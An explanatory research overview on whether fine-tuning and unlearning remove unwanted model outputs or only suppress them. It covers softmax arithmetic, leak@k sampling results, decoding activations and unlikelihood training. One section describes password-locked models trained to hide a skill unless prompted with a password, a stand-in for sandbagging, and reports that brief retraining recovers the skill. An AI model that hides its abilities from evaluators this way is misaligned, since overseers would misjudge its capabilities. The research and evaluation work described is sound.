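# Can fine-tuning remove incoherent and false outputs from a language model, or only suppress them?

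## How a language model assigns probabilities and how training changes them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment. A separate step picks one fragment and adds it to the passage, and the process repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of existing text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller amount of carefully chosen material, so that it answers questions directly, makes fewer false claims and refuses certain requests. Fine-tuning makes bad outputs rarer, but researchers disagree about whether it removes them or only lowers their probability, in which case the right input or a little more training could bring them back. Researchers have studied this question for both incoherent or false text and harmful text, which the model produces by the same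 process.

### From scores to probabilities

The fragments are called tokens, and they can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) use the string abcababc to show how a common procedure builds a vocabulary of tokens. The most frequent neighbouring pair is ab, so the procedure replaces it with a new symbol d, which gives dcddc. Now dc is the most frequent pair, and replacing it with e gives ede. On internet text, the same procedure produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most common words are a single token.

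At each step the network condenses the text so far into one list of numbers. It compares this list with another list, learned in training, for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score, or logit. The tokens' lists stay fixed once training ends, but the list for the text changes with the text, so the same token can score high in one context and low in another, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken*.

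Scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

probability of token i = exp(score of i / T) ÷ sum over all tokens j of exp(score of j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Hydari and Iqbal give an example in which a customer-service system has four possible next steps, which are to look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At T = 1 the exponentials of these scores are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With the same scores, the probability of denying the request falls to 0.001 at T = 0.5 and rises to 0.079 at T = 2.

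The softmax gives every token a probability greater than zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. The probabilities must also sum to one, so when training lowers the probability of one output, it must raise the probability of others.

A decoder then chooses the token. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable one. A sampling decoder draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in the example it would deny the request about once in fifty runs. Some decoders first keep only the k most probable tokens, or the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, and set the probabilities of the rest to zero. This can make a token impossible without any training, but only in contexts where it ranks below the cutoff.

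The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. A reply of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.12. If one of those tokens drops to 0.001 and the others stay at 0.9, the reply's probability falls to about 1 in 7,400. It would fall to nearly the same figure if all twenty dropped to about 0.64, so you can't tell from a low probability alone whether training changed the whole reply or a single token.

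A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible continuations of a prompt. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Many sequences can express the same answer, so a probability of 0.40 for "the wrong answer" is the sum of the probabilities of every wording of that answer.

### Pretraining and three kinds of fine-tuning

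The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the network's parameters until its output distribution resembles that of the training text. Baptista and colleagues report that Meta's LLaMA-3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, up from 2 trillion for LLaMA-2. The usual measure of how far the two distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over passages in the data, of the logarithm of each passage's probability in the data divided by its probability under the model. If the model gave zero probability to a passage that does occur, the divergence would be infinite. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to give some probability to everything people write, including their mistakes. Developers remove some harmful material and duplicates beforehand, but no filter removes every false statement.

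Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the output of a model before fine-tuning with that of a fine-tuned one. He gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped. Fine-tuning changed the text after the name, which both models got right.

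Imitation is the simplest kind of fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to predict those replies token by token. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the same as in pretraining, except that it is computed only on the reply's tokens. The data contains no bad replies, so they become less probable only because training makes the good ones more probable.

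Preference training adds the missing negative signal. People, or another model, compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score such that the chance of a judge preferring one reply over another depends only on the difference between their scores. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores, and charge it a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from its starting point as measured by the KL divergence. Lambert derives the best possible solution to this problem:

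new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. At its optimum, preference training reweights the starting model's probabilities. A bad reply can lose nearly all of its probability, but no finite reward reduces it to zero. Real training only approximates this solution, and the formula does not determine how small the remaining probability gets.

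Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs, widening the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected reply. The objective depends only on this gap, so both replies can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Lambert calls this preference displacement. Some researchers think the lost probability goes to replies that neither side of the data covers, though Lambert adds that the practical effect is not well understood. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) attributes the displacement to the softmax, which makes probabilities sum to one, so probability removed from some outputs must go to others. The training objective does not control which outputs gain probability, and they can be ones that were already likely.

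Reinforcement learning can also work without human judgements when a program can check the result, as in mathematics or code. The model produces several answers to each question, the program marks them, and training shifts probability towards the correct ones, often over hundreds or thousands of passes through the same questions. A problem that the model always or never solves has no effect, because all its answers get the same mark, so many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 per cent of the time. Training also doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of an output too rare to appear among the sampled answers.

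Researchers disagree about how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. Lambert describes it as elicitation, meaning that it draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, which suggests that the unwanted abilities remain too. But he limits this idea to light fine-tuning. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, took 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, and reinforcement learning's share of training has grown since then.

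### Incoherence, falsehood, abstention and safety refusal

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. "Capital the Australia of is of Canberra of" is incoherent output because the words don't form a sentence. A reply can also be incoherent in its reasoning, by contradicting itself or the conversation. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is a fluent falsehood. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) stresses that a falsehood need not be a random guess, since models also reproduce common misconceptions. "I don't know" is an abstention. If the user instead asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, the reply "I can't help with that" is a safety refusal.

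The last two look alike in a model's output, and the literature does not always separate them. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusal over possible harm. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates the two in its title, and puts questions about events after the training data ends under "cannot". *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) makes the same distinction in different terms. OpenAI (2025) also separates them in the published rules for its models, which list expressing uncertainty as one remedy for error and reserve refusal or a safe partial answer for certain harmful instructions.

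Here, a refusal is any reply that declines to answer. An abstention declines for lack of knowledge, and a safety refusal declines because the request is disallowed. The distinction affects what can be recovered, because a model that honestly says "I don't know" may have nothing better than a guess, while a model that gives a safety refusal may be able to produce a complete and accurate answer.

### One question, three methods

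Suppose a model gives four kinds of reply to a question: the correct answer with probability 0.50, one particular wrong answer with probability 0.40, "I don't know" with probability 0.05 and garbled text with probability 0.05. Three developers try to deal with the wrong answer.

Method A moves 0.36 from the wrong answer to the correct one. Method B moves the same 0.36 to "I don't know". Method C leaves the model alone and adds an output filter, a separate check on the finished text, which catches 90 per cent of the wrong answers and replaces them with a notice. (This filter never blocks a correct answer, which is kinder than real filters are.)

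| What the user sees | Before | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| "I don't know" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Garbled text | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Filter's notice | – | – | – | 0.36 |
| Wrong answer, as the model writes it | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Measuring only how often users see the wrong answer would not distinguish the three systems. Repeating the same question would not distinguish them either. If a user asks fifty times and each attempt is independent, every system has about an 87 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer at least once.

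Only method A makes the model more useful. It multiplies the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by 17, which by Lambert's formula requires a reward difference of about 2.8β. The developer needs to know the correct answer in order to reward it.

Method B is less demanding, and researchers train models in much this way. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a model one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is two points, answering scores better than abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above two thirds. The model in the example commits to an answer with probability 0.90 and gives the correct one with probability 0.50, so it is right in 56 per cent of the cases where it commits. If it cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, it scores better by abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility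 Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the size of the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. A strict version of that training would also lose some correct answers, and the 0.50 in the table does not reflect that loss.

Under Method C, the model still writes the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. If a change in wording cut the filter's catch rate from 90 to 50 per cent, users would see the wrong answer in 20 per cent of replies, even though the model had not changed.

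Methods A and B did change the model, but the table describes only one prompt. If the same question is asked in multiple-choice form without an "I don't know" option, the probability that Method B assigned to that reply must be redistributed among the others. The wrong answer rises to only about 7 per cent if the other replies keep their new proportions, but to about 42 per cent if the old proportions return. The table can't show which will happen, because both cases look identical on the original prompt. Method A's result is uncertain for a similar reason, since a differently worded question produces different scores and the correct answer may not keep its lead.

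So three systems with the same 4 per cent probability of giving the wrong answer may have little else in common. What happens to that probability in each system when someone writes a prompt to elicit the wrong answer, tries thousands of times, or trains the system further?

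## What it means for an output to be suppressed or removed

The softmax gives every output a probability above zero, leaving aside numbers so small that the computer rounds them to zero. If we used the simplest definition of removal, that an output's probability reaches zero, then no fine-tuning has ever removed an output.

Truncated sampling gives some tokens a probability of zero, whether it limits the number of tokens (top-k sampling) or their combined probability (nucleus or top-p sampling). Greedy decoding is the extreme case, because it gives one continuation a probability of 1 and every other continuation a probability of 0 (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*). These zeros come from a rule that the operator applies after the model has computed its probabilities, and anyone who controls the decoder can change that rule, so they don't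 count as removal. If they did, switching to greedy decoding would remove almost everything a model could write, and switching back would restore it.

An output is suppressed if it is rare in ordinary use but a stated test recovers it. It is removed if a stated test fails to recover it with a stated amount of effort. The same output can therefore count as removed under one test and suppressed under another. For example, repeating a question a thousand times might fail to recover it, while retraining the model for a day might succeed.

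Other writers define the two words differently. Much of the evidence comes from unlearning, training intended to delete chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) use "removal" for taking the effect of particular training data out of a model, typically by training a new one without that data, and "suppression" for limiting a model's output. *SoK* (2025), a survey, sorts methods by which of the two their designers intended. Both usages describe what the developer did or wanted, so a user can't tell from them whether the output will come back. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) comes closer to a definition based on testing. It recommends that every claim of forgetting list the ways evaluators tried to get the knowledge out of the model, because in its experiments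 the verdict could change when they asked the same questions in another language.

### How small is negligible?

Suppose an output has probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance that it never appears in N attempts is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With N = 1,000 attempts, the chance of getting the output at least once is 63 per cent for p = 0.001 and 0.1 per cent for p = 0.000001. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) solves the formula for N to find how many attempts are needed for a chosen chance of success. A 95 per cent chance requires 2,995 attempts at p = 0.001 and about 3 million at p = 0.000001.

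An output's probability is negligible if the output is unlikely to appear even once in the number of attempts considered. A probability of one in a million is negligible for a person who asks a question a thousand times, but a service that receives the question ten million times a day would give the output about ten times a day. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) accounts for this by defining extraction in terms of the number of queries and the chance that at least one of them succeeds.

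If a tester samples a thousand replies and finds no bad output, they can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of a bad output in any one reply is below about 0.3 per cent. That limit is 3,000 times higher than one in a million.

A tester who already knows the exact text can calculate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to produce it. Cooper and colleagues did this for 50-token passages from books, using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They compared each book with a similar one outside the training data to see how probable a passage could be without the model having memorized it. For some books, a probability of 10^−27 was enough to count as evidence of memorization. At a billion attempts per second, it would take about 95 billion years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing such a passage. Yet 10^−27 over 50 tokens is an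 average of about 0.29 per token, which is far better than blind guessing. A model can therefore still contain a good deal of information about an output that has a negligible probability of appearing in practice.

### Five tests

The evidence on suppression and removal comes from five kinds of test, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the tester does | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
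| Ordinary prompts | Asks as a normal user would and reads one reply | Access as a user |
| Repeated sampling | Asks the same question many times | The same access and a larger budget |
| Adversarial prompts | Searches for an input that draws the output out | Skill or computing power, and for some searches the parameters |
| Changes to internal activations | Alters the numbers passing through the network while it runs | The parameters |
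| Further training | Trains the model on examples or rewards | The parameters or a fine-tuning service |

The tests are ordered by how much access they require and how far they interfere with the model. A later test won't necessarily recover more than an earlier one, because a large budget can make up for limited access.

Adversarial prompts must be restricted, because a prompt can supply the output it is meant to recover. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model possesses a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. If the capability is translating French words, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. The same problem arises with memorized text. When Cooper and colleagues told a fine-tuned model,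 OLMo 2 32B Instruct, to repeat passages, it copied passages from its training data and from elsewhere at equal rates, so a successful copy was not evidence of memorization.

Further training has a similar weakness, since it can teach the model something new. Greenblatt and colleagues note that when fine-tuning undoes safety training, it isn't always clear whether the fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability or reteaches a lost one. One control is to give the same training to a model that never had the ability and compare how quickly the two models improve.

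One recovery is enough to show that the output was not removed under that test, but a tester who fails to recover it might have succeeded with more resources or a better prompt. A claim of removal should therefore include the test conditions, such as "not recovered in 1,000 English replies per question at temperature 1".

### What repeated sampling recovers

Until recently, most researchers judged unlearning by a single greedy reply to each question. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) proposed evaluating the whole output distribution instead. They sample many replies to a question, score how much each one leaks, and calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next reply will leak. If the score is yes or no, the limit comes from the binomial distribution. If replies can leak partly, the limit is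 the share of replies that score above a chosen level plus a margin, which is 3.8 percentage points for 1,024 replies at 95 per cent confidence.

They tried this on a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Under greedy decoding the model appeared to have forgotten them, but for 38 per cent of the questions the upper limit on leakage was above 10 per cent. This limit includes a margin for uncertainty and rises when there are fewer samples, so it does not mean that a tenth of the replies leaked. Sampling did, however, produce correct answers that a single greedy reply had missed. The same method gave a similar result for harmful text. On requests from JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful behaviours, sampled replies from three small models were more toxic on average than greedy decoding indicated.

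An average doesn't show what a persistent user can obtain. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure the most revealing of k replies. Formally, leak@k is the expected value of the highest leakage score among k independent replies to a question, averaged over the questions. To estimate it, they draw 200 replies per question and calculate how often a random group of k would include a leak. If c of the n replies leak, that chance is

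1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 2 of the 200 replies leak. The estimate is 1 per cent for one reply and 54 per cent for 64.

The main experiment uses TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, on all the questions, then applied several unlearning methods to make it forget 20 of the authors. GradDiff lowers the probability of the unwanted answers while continuing to train on the others. NPO, or negative preference optimization, resembles preference training with only the rejected replies, and BLUR-NPO is a variant that treats forgetting the unwanted answers and keeping the rest as separate priorities. LoUK is another recent method, and RULE is the researchers' own. A separate model checked whether each reply implied the correct answer. The figures below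 are for sampling at temperature 1 with no truncation.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |

LoUK appears to leak little in one reply, but a user who asks 128 times can expect to see 60 per cent of the answers. In the last row, a model that had never seen the 20 authors gave 62 per cent of the answers within 128 replies, more than LoUK or BLUR-NPO. A model can guess the answers to many of the questions, such as which genre an author writes in, so leakage of 0.6 on this benchmark does not show that knowledge survived. NPO's 0.745 is better evidence of incomplete forgetting because it is above the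 0.62 baseline.

RULE samples replies from the partly unlearned model, adds any leaked material to the set to be forgotten, and trains the model again, for three rounds. The resulting model scores 0.041, far below a model never trained on the authors it was meant to forget, so RULE must have made the model avoid correct answers it would otherwise have guessed. It did so without lowering the model's score on the authors it was meant to remember.

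Under greedy decoding the NPO model leaked on 19 per cent of the questions, and with sampling it leaked in 20.5 per cent of replies. The average barely moved because two changes nearly cancelled out. Questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding now leaked in 10.7 per cent of replies, while the rate for those that had leaked fell from 100 to 62.4 per cent. Over 128 attempts, the model revealed about three quarters of the answers. It would have revealed practically all of them if every question had a 20 per cent chance of leaking on each attempt, so the probability for the remaining quarter must have been much lower.

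Scholten and colleagues suggested making the model concentrate its probability on a single reply, so that repeated sampling would reveal less. This did not help under leak@k, where NPO with their addition scored 0.764 at 128 replies.

Top-p truncation had a large effect on leakage. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely grew with the number of replies, even at temperature 1, but with top-p at 1.0 it grew even at temperature 0.2. A developer who tested only at top-p 0.2 would report successful unlearning when the low leakage was due to the decoding setting.

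On MUSE-News, a benchmark of questions about BBC articles, the score measures how much of a short correct answer appears in the reply. For LLaMA2-7B unlearned with NPO, the score rose from 0.23 with one reply to 0.94 with 128. One correct answer was £45.50, the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland. In replies that leaked it, the model gave the 4 after the pound sign an average probability of 0.18 and the final 0 an average of 0.86. These averages cover only two replies, but they fit the idea that unlearning mainly blocks the start of an answer.

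The third benchmark, WMDP, covers hazardous biology. Zephyr-7B trained with NPO scored 26 per cent on its four-option questions, close to chance, however many times Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it 94 per cent of the time. When they asked for answers in its own words, it often wrote gibberish, so the training had prevented hazardous answers but introduced incoherent ones.

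Sampling more replies from a model can matter more than having deeper access to it. In a later comparison on TOFU, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports a leakage score for NPO of 18.6 per cent in ordinary use and 20.4 per cent after retraining on a little of the forgotten material. The best of 64 replies from the model before this retraining leaked 75.9 per cent of the answers.

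### Text, tendency and knowledge

When an output comes back after fine-tuning, the text, the tendency to produce it or the knowledge behind it may have survived. The text is one specific sequence of words. Training against a fixed list of bad replies can make those exact replies rare but leave their paraphrases as likely as before, which is why RULE trains on the model's own outputs. The tendency is how likely the model is to give the output, in any wording, across the situations in which people use the model. The knowledge is the information in the parameters that the model could use to construct the output.

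Developers who want a model to stop asserting a falsehood don't need to remove its ability to write or recognise it. A model that corrects someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia has to be able to write the false claim, and it helps if the model can recognise a common mistake. For weapon instructions, developers may want to remove the knowledge itself, because any wording of it could do harm.

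A model can retain knowledge even if it never outputs the text that expresses it. In a 2026 paper, Reisizadeh and colleagues explain this with a property of the softmax. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5. If a change in the network's internal numbers raises all the scores equally, those numbers can carry information that doesn't affect the output. The paper's theorem limits how much the next token can reveal about this hidden information. The limit shrinks to zero as the final step becomes insensitive to the internal change, even if the amount of information inside the network stays the same.

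The theorem shows that hidden knowledge is possible, but not that unlearning leaves any behind. To test whether it does, the researchers trained new decoders to read answers from the activations of individual layers, using 80 per cent of the questions for training and the rest for testing. One MUSE-News question was about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, while decoders attached to an earlier layer of the same models all gave the correct answer, 2005. Across several methods and benchmarks, the decoders generally recovered more knowledge than appeared in the models' own replies. Reading activations is a milder intervention than altering them, but it needs the same access. It also depends on a specially trained decoder, so it is evidence about the knowledge in the model and not about what a user would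 see.

### Three hard cases

A claim that an output has been suppressed or removed should specify the context in which that output is an error. Suppose a language model writes "recieve" for "receive" once in a million uses. That rate is negligible for one person's letters but not for a service that writes the word ten million times a day. Suppose the model also gives "recieve" when someone asks for a common misspelling of the word. By the definition above, the text "recieve" is then only suppressed. But if the claim is about errors in ordinary writing, which the developer wanted to prevent, this answer doesn't count as a recovery of the error, because it is a correct answer to a question about spelling.

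The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues are a harder case because the researchers hid a skill on purpose. They fine-tuned a model on a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and on a much weaker model's answers to the same kind of question when it did not. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate one with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password. An evaluator without the password would see poor code and might conclude that the model lacked the skill.

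In further training on tasks with long answers, such as code and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often recovered performance on others, even when each subject had its own password. One example can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the skill, and by the definition above, the earlier training had only suppressed it.

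Training with rewards but no demonstrations was less reliable. The mathematics model imitated such a weak solver that it hardly ever produced a correct solution for training to reinforce. A tester who used only rewards could have wrongly concluded that the skill had been removed.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real hidden skills may be harder to bring out than ones installed by brief fine-tuning. When they trained very small models with the lock from the start, unlocking took two to four times as much data, though still not much. They also made no effort to protect their models against adversarial prompts, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well such prompts would have worked.

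The remaining case is a model retrained without the unwanted data, which researchers often call the gold standard of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues object that this doesn't guarantee anything about outputs, since a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman could still produce something that looks like him. The TOFU results support this for text, and *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) also found that a model trained without data about the forgotten authors often answered questions about them correctly. *Leak@k* gives an example from MUSE-News, a question about the new number of a Polish bus, route 666 to Hel. A model that had not trained on the article gave the right answer, 669, within 64 replies, and the question already contained the first two digits.

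The same should apply to false statements. A model that had never read that Sydney is Australia's capital could still guess it, because Sydney is the country's largest city.

By the definitions used here, these outputs are not removed, because repeated sampling recovers them. This conclusion is right about what users may see but would be wrong about memory, because the model had no memory of the material to lose. To tell whether an output comes from memory, a tester needs a baseline from comparable material or a comparable model. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B completed ten-token endings from Wikipedia articles it had never seen about 24 per cent as often as endings from articles in its training data. Without that comparison, a tester would have counted every successful completion of training text as memorized, including those the model could have produced by prediction alone.

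## Making incoherent text unlikely

Most of the evidence so far concerns knowledge that developers wanted to delete. Incoherence is a different problem because it depends on context. "I love running" is coherent unless the speaker has just said that she hates running. Training therefore has to make the sentence unlikely in that context while leaving it likely in others.

### Kinds of incoherence

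The most obvious incoherent outputs repeat a phrase, copy the prompt or string together words that don't form a sentence. A program can detect many of these by counting repeated words.

A well-formed reply can still contradict the conversation. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a dialogue model that has to play a speaker with two cats but tells the user it has no pets. The survey separates contradictions like this from statements that the source text neither supports nor rules out, which may be true. It cites findings that more than half of the unsupported people, places and other entities in machine-written summaries were factually correct.

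A model can also contradict itself across conversations, for example by giving two users incompatible answers to the same question. Nobody can detect this from one conversation, since each reply may look fine.

A model's outputs can be coherent and false. For example, a model might generate the statements "Sydney is Australia's capital", "The Australian parliament meets in Sydney" and "Canberra is not the capital". These statements agree with each other, but all three are false. Outputs that name Canberra as the capital but place parliament in Sydney are less coherent and more accurate.

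### Penalising listed continuations

Imitation training uses only good replies, so it lowers the probability of bad ones indirectly. Unlikelihood training adds a list of bad continuations and a penalty on each of them. Welleck and colleagues introduced it to stop language models repeating themselves, and Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended it to dialogue. At each position in the text, the loss is

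−log p(good token) + α × sum over listed bad tokens of −log(1 − p(bad token))

The first term is the ordinary loss, and α sets the weight of the penalty. A bad token with probability 0.9 has a penalty of 2.30, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 at a probability of 0.01.

Because of the softmax, each training step with the unlikelihood penalty lowers the bad token's score in proportion to the token's own probability, so the effect weakens as the token becomes rare. Gradient ascent, which reverses the ordinary loss, pushes the score down harder as the token gets rarer, and this can break a model's answers. The unlikelihood penalty also raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability, so most of the lost probability goes to tokens that were already likely. The ordinary loss helps direct it towards good tokens.

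To train a model against repeating text, Li and colleagues let it write a reply and used a program to mark every token in a sequence of words that had already appeared in the prompt (copying) or earlier in the reply (repetition). They then penalised the marked tokens during training. The model was small by current standards, with eight layers to read the conversation and eight to write the reply, and had learned from about 2.2 billion Reddit examples.

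In the ordinary model's replies to ELI5, a collection of questions that need long answers, 61.7 per cent of word sequences were duplicates. Penalising repetition reduced this to 5.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in human replies, and human judges preferred the new answers. The results were more mixed on Wizard of Wikipedia, in which the model discusses a topic using supplied passages. The figures are the share of word sequences that the model copied or repeated.

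| Training | Copied from the prompt | Repeated within the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 0.441 | 0.014 |
| Penalty on copying | 0.229 | 0.037 |
| Penalty on repetition | 0.426 | 0.001 |
| Both penalties | 0.313 | 0.009 |
| Human replies | 0.160 | 0.001 |

The penalty on copying halved copying but more than doubled repetition. Penalising both reduced both, though the model copied more than with the copying penalty alone.

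These results are for greedy decoding. Beam search instead compares several partial replies and looks for the most probable complete one. With beam search, the model trained with both penalties copied 44.5 per cent of its word sequences, up from 31.3 per cent. Changing the decoder therefore brought back much of the copying, although this model still copied less than the ordinary one, whose rate rose to 58.2 per cent.

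Another experiment penalised words that the model used more often than people do. The most common words made up 49.1 per cent of the ordinary model's output and 40 per cent of human text. A strong penalty reduced their share of the model's output to 39.9 per cent, but moderately common words made up most of the difference, rising from 28.2 to 33.9 per cent, above the human level of 30 per cent. The rarest words rose only from 6.8 to 7.3 per cent, below the human level of 10 per cent. This fits the calculation above, in which likely alternatives gain the most.

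Counting words isn't enough to identify contradictions, so Li and colleagues used a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They trained the model to imitate the compatible pairs and penalised it on about 110,000 contradictory ones. They then measured perplexity, the inverse of the average probability per token, so a higher figure means a less likely sentence.

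| Continuation | One earlier sentence: before | After | Full dialogue: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Implied by an earlier sentence | 17.5 | 26.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 |

Before this training, the model gave a neutral sentence a higher probability than a contradictory one in only 18 per cent of comparisons. Li and colleagues think this is because a contradiction often shares most of its words with the sentence it contradicts. After training, the model gave the neutral sentence the higher probability in 78 per cent of comparisons, and its perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

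The effect was much weaker in full dialogues. At the average perplexities in the table, a five-token contradiction became about 3 million times less likely after a single earlier sentence, but only about 17 times less likely in a full dialogue. The model gave neutral sentences a higher probability than contradictions in about 70 per cent of cases, up from 37 per cent.

In one example, the training made the model better at predicting where a sentence belonged, rather than simply suppressing certain words. It raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 after a speaker said that she did not like running, but lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 after she said that she did, so the model could still write the sentence.

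These experiments measured the probability the model assigned to sentences the researchers supplied. They do not show how often the model would contradict itself in text it generated, and the researchers did not search for prompts that would bring the contradictions back.

### Contradictions between separate answers

Unlikelihood training needs to know in advance which continuations are bad. When two answers from separate conversations contradict each other, there may be nothing wrong with either one alone. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore propose scoring groups of replies together. Training would maximise

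ordinary objective + λ × average consistency score

where λ sets the importance of consistency. The score is 0 when the replies fit together and −1 when they do not. For example, a developer could ask the same factual question with and without a hint about the user's opinion, and give a score of −1 if the answer changes to match the opinion, a fault that researchers call sycophancy.

A model that refuses every question never contradicts itself, so it can get a perfect consistency score without saying anything useful. Pres and colleagues keep the ordinary objective in the formula for this reason. They also cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can worsen sycophancy in models built to study it.

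Rewarding agreement can make a model more or less accurate, depending on whether its most likely answer is correct. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6 and "Sydney" with probability 0.4, however the user words the question. "Canberra" then agrees with a second, independent answer 60 per cent of the time and "Sydney" only 40 per cent, so a reward for agreement favours "Canberra". If the probabilities were reversed, the same reward would train the model to say "Sydney" every time.

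A model's more common answer is often the right one. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding agreement between answers to paraphrased questions improved accuracy as well as consistency, even when the reward did not use the correct answers. The paper attributes this to models reproducing correct answers across different wordings more reliably than invented ones. It also reports that some outputs became consistent but wrong.

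This explanation should work less well for weak models, whose most common answer is more often wrong. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared accuracy with consistency across paraphrased questions. The correlation was 0.79 among larger models but −0.51 among smaller ones, where the more consistent models tended to be less accurate.

Reinforcement learning can also increase agreement between models without increasing their accuracy. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026), researchers trained two small models on medical calculations and gave their written reasoning to five other models. The five models agreed with each other more often when the reasoning came from the trained versions. Their average accuracy rose with one trained model's reasoning but did not change with the other's.

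What a model says about itself can contradict what it does. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe how it handles a type of request and, in a separate prompt, gave it such a request. The model itself scored, from several philosophical viewpoints, whether the reply followed the stated rule. The researchers could then remove a mismatch by training the model to change either its behaviour or its description.

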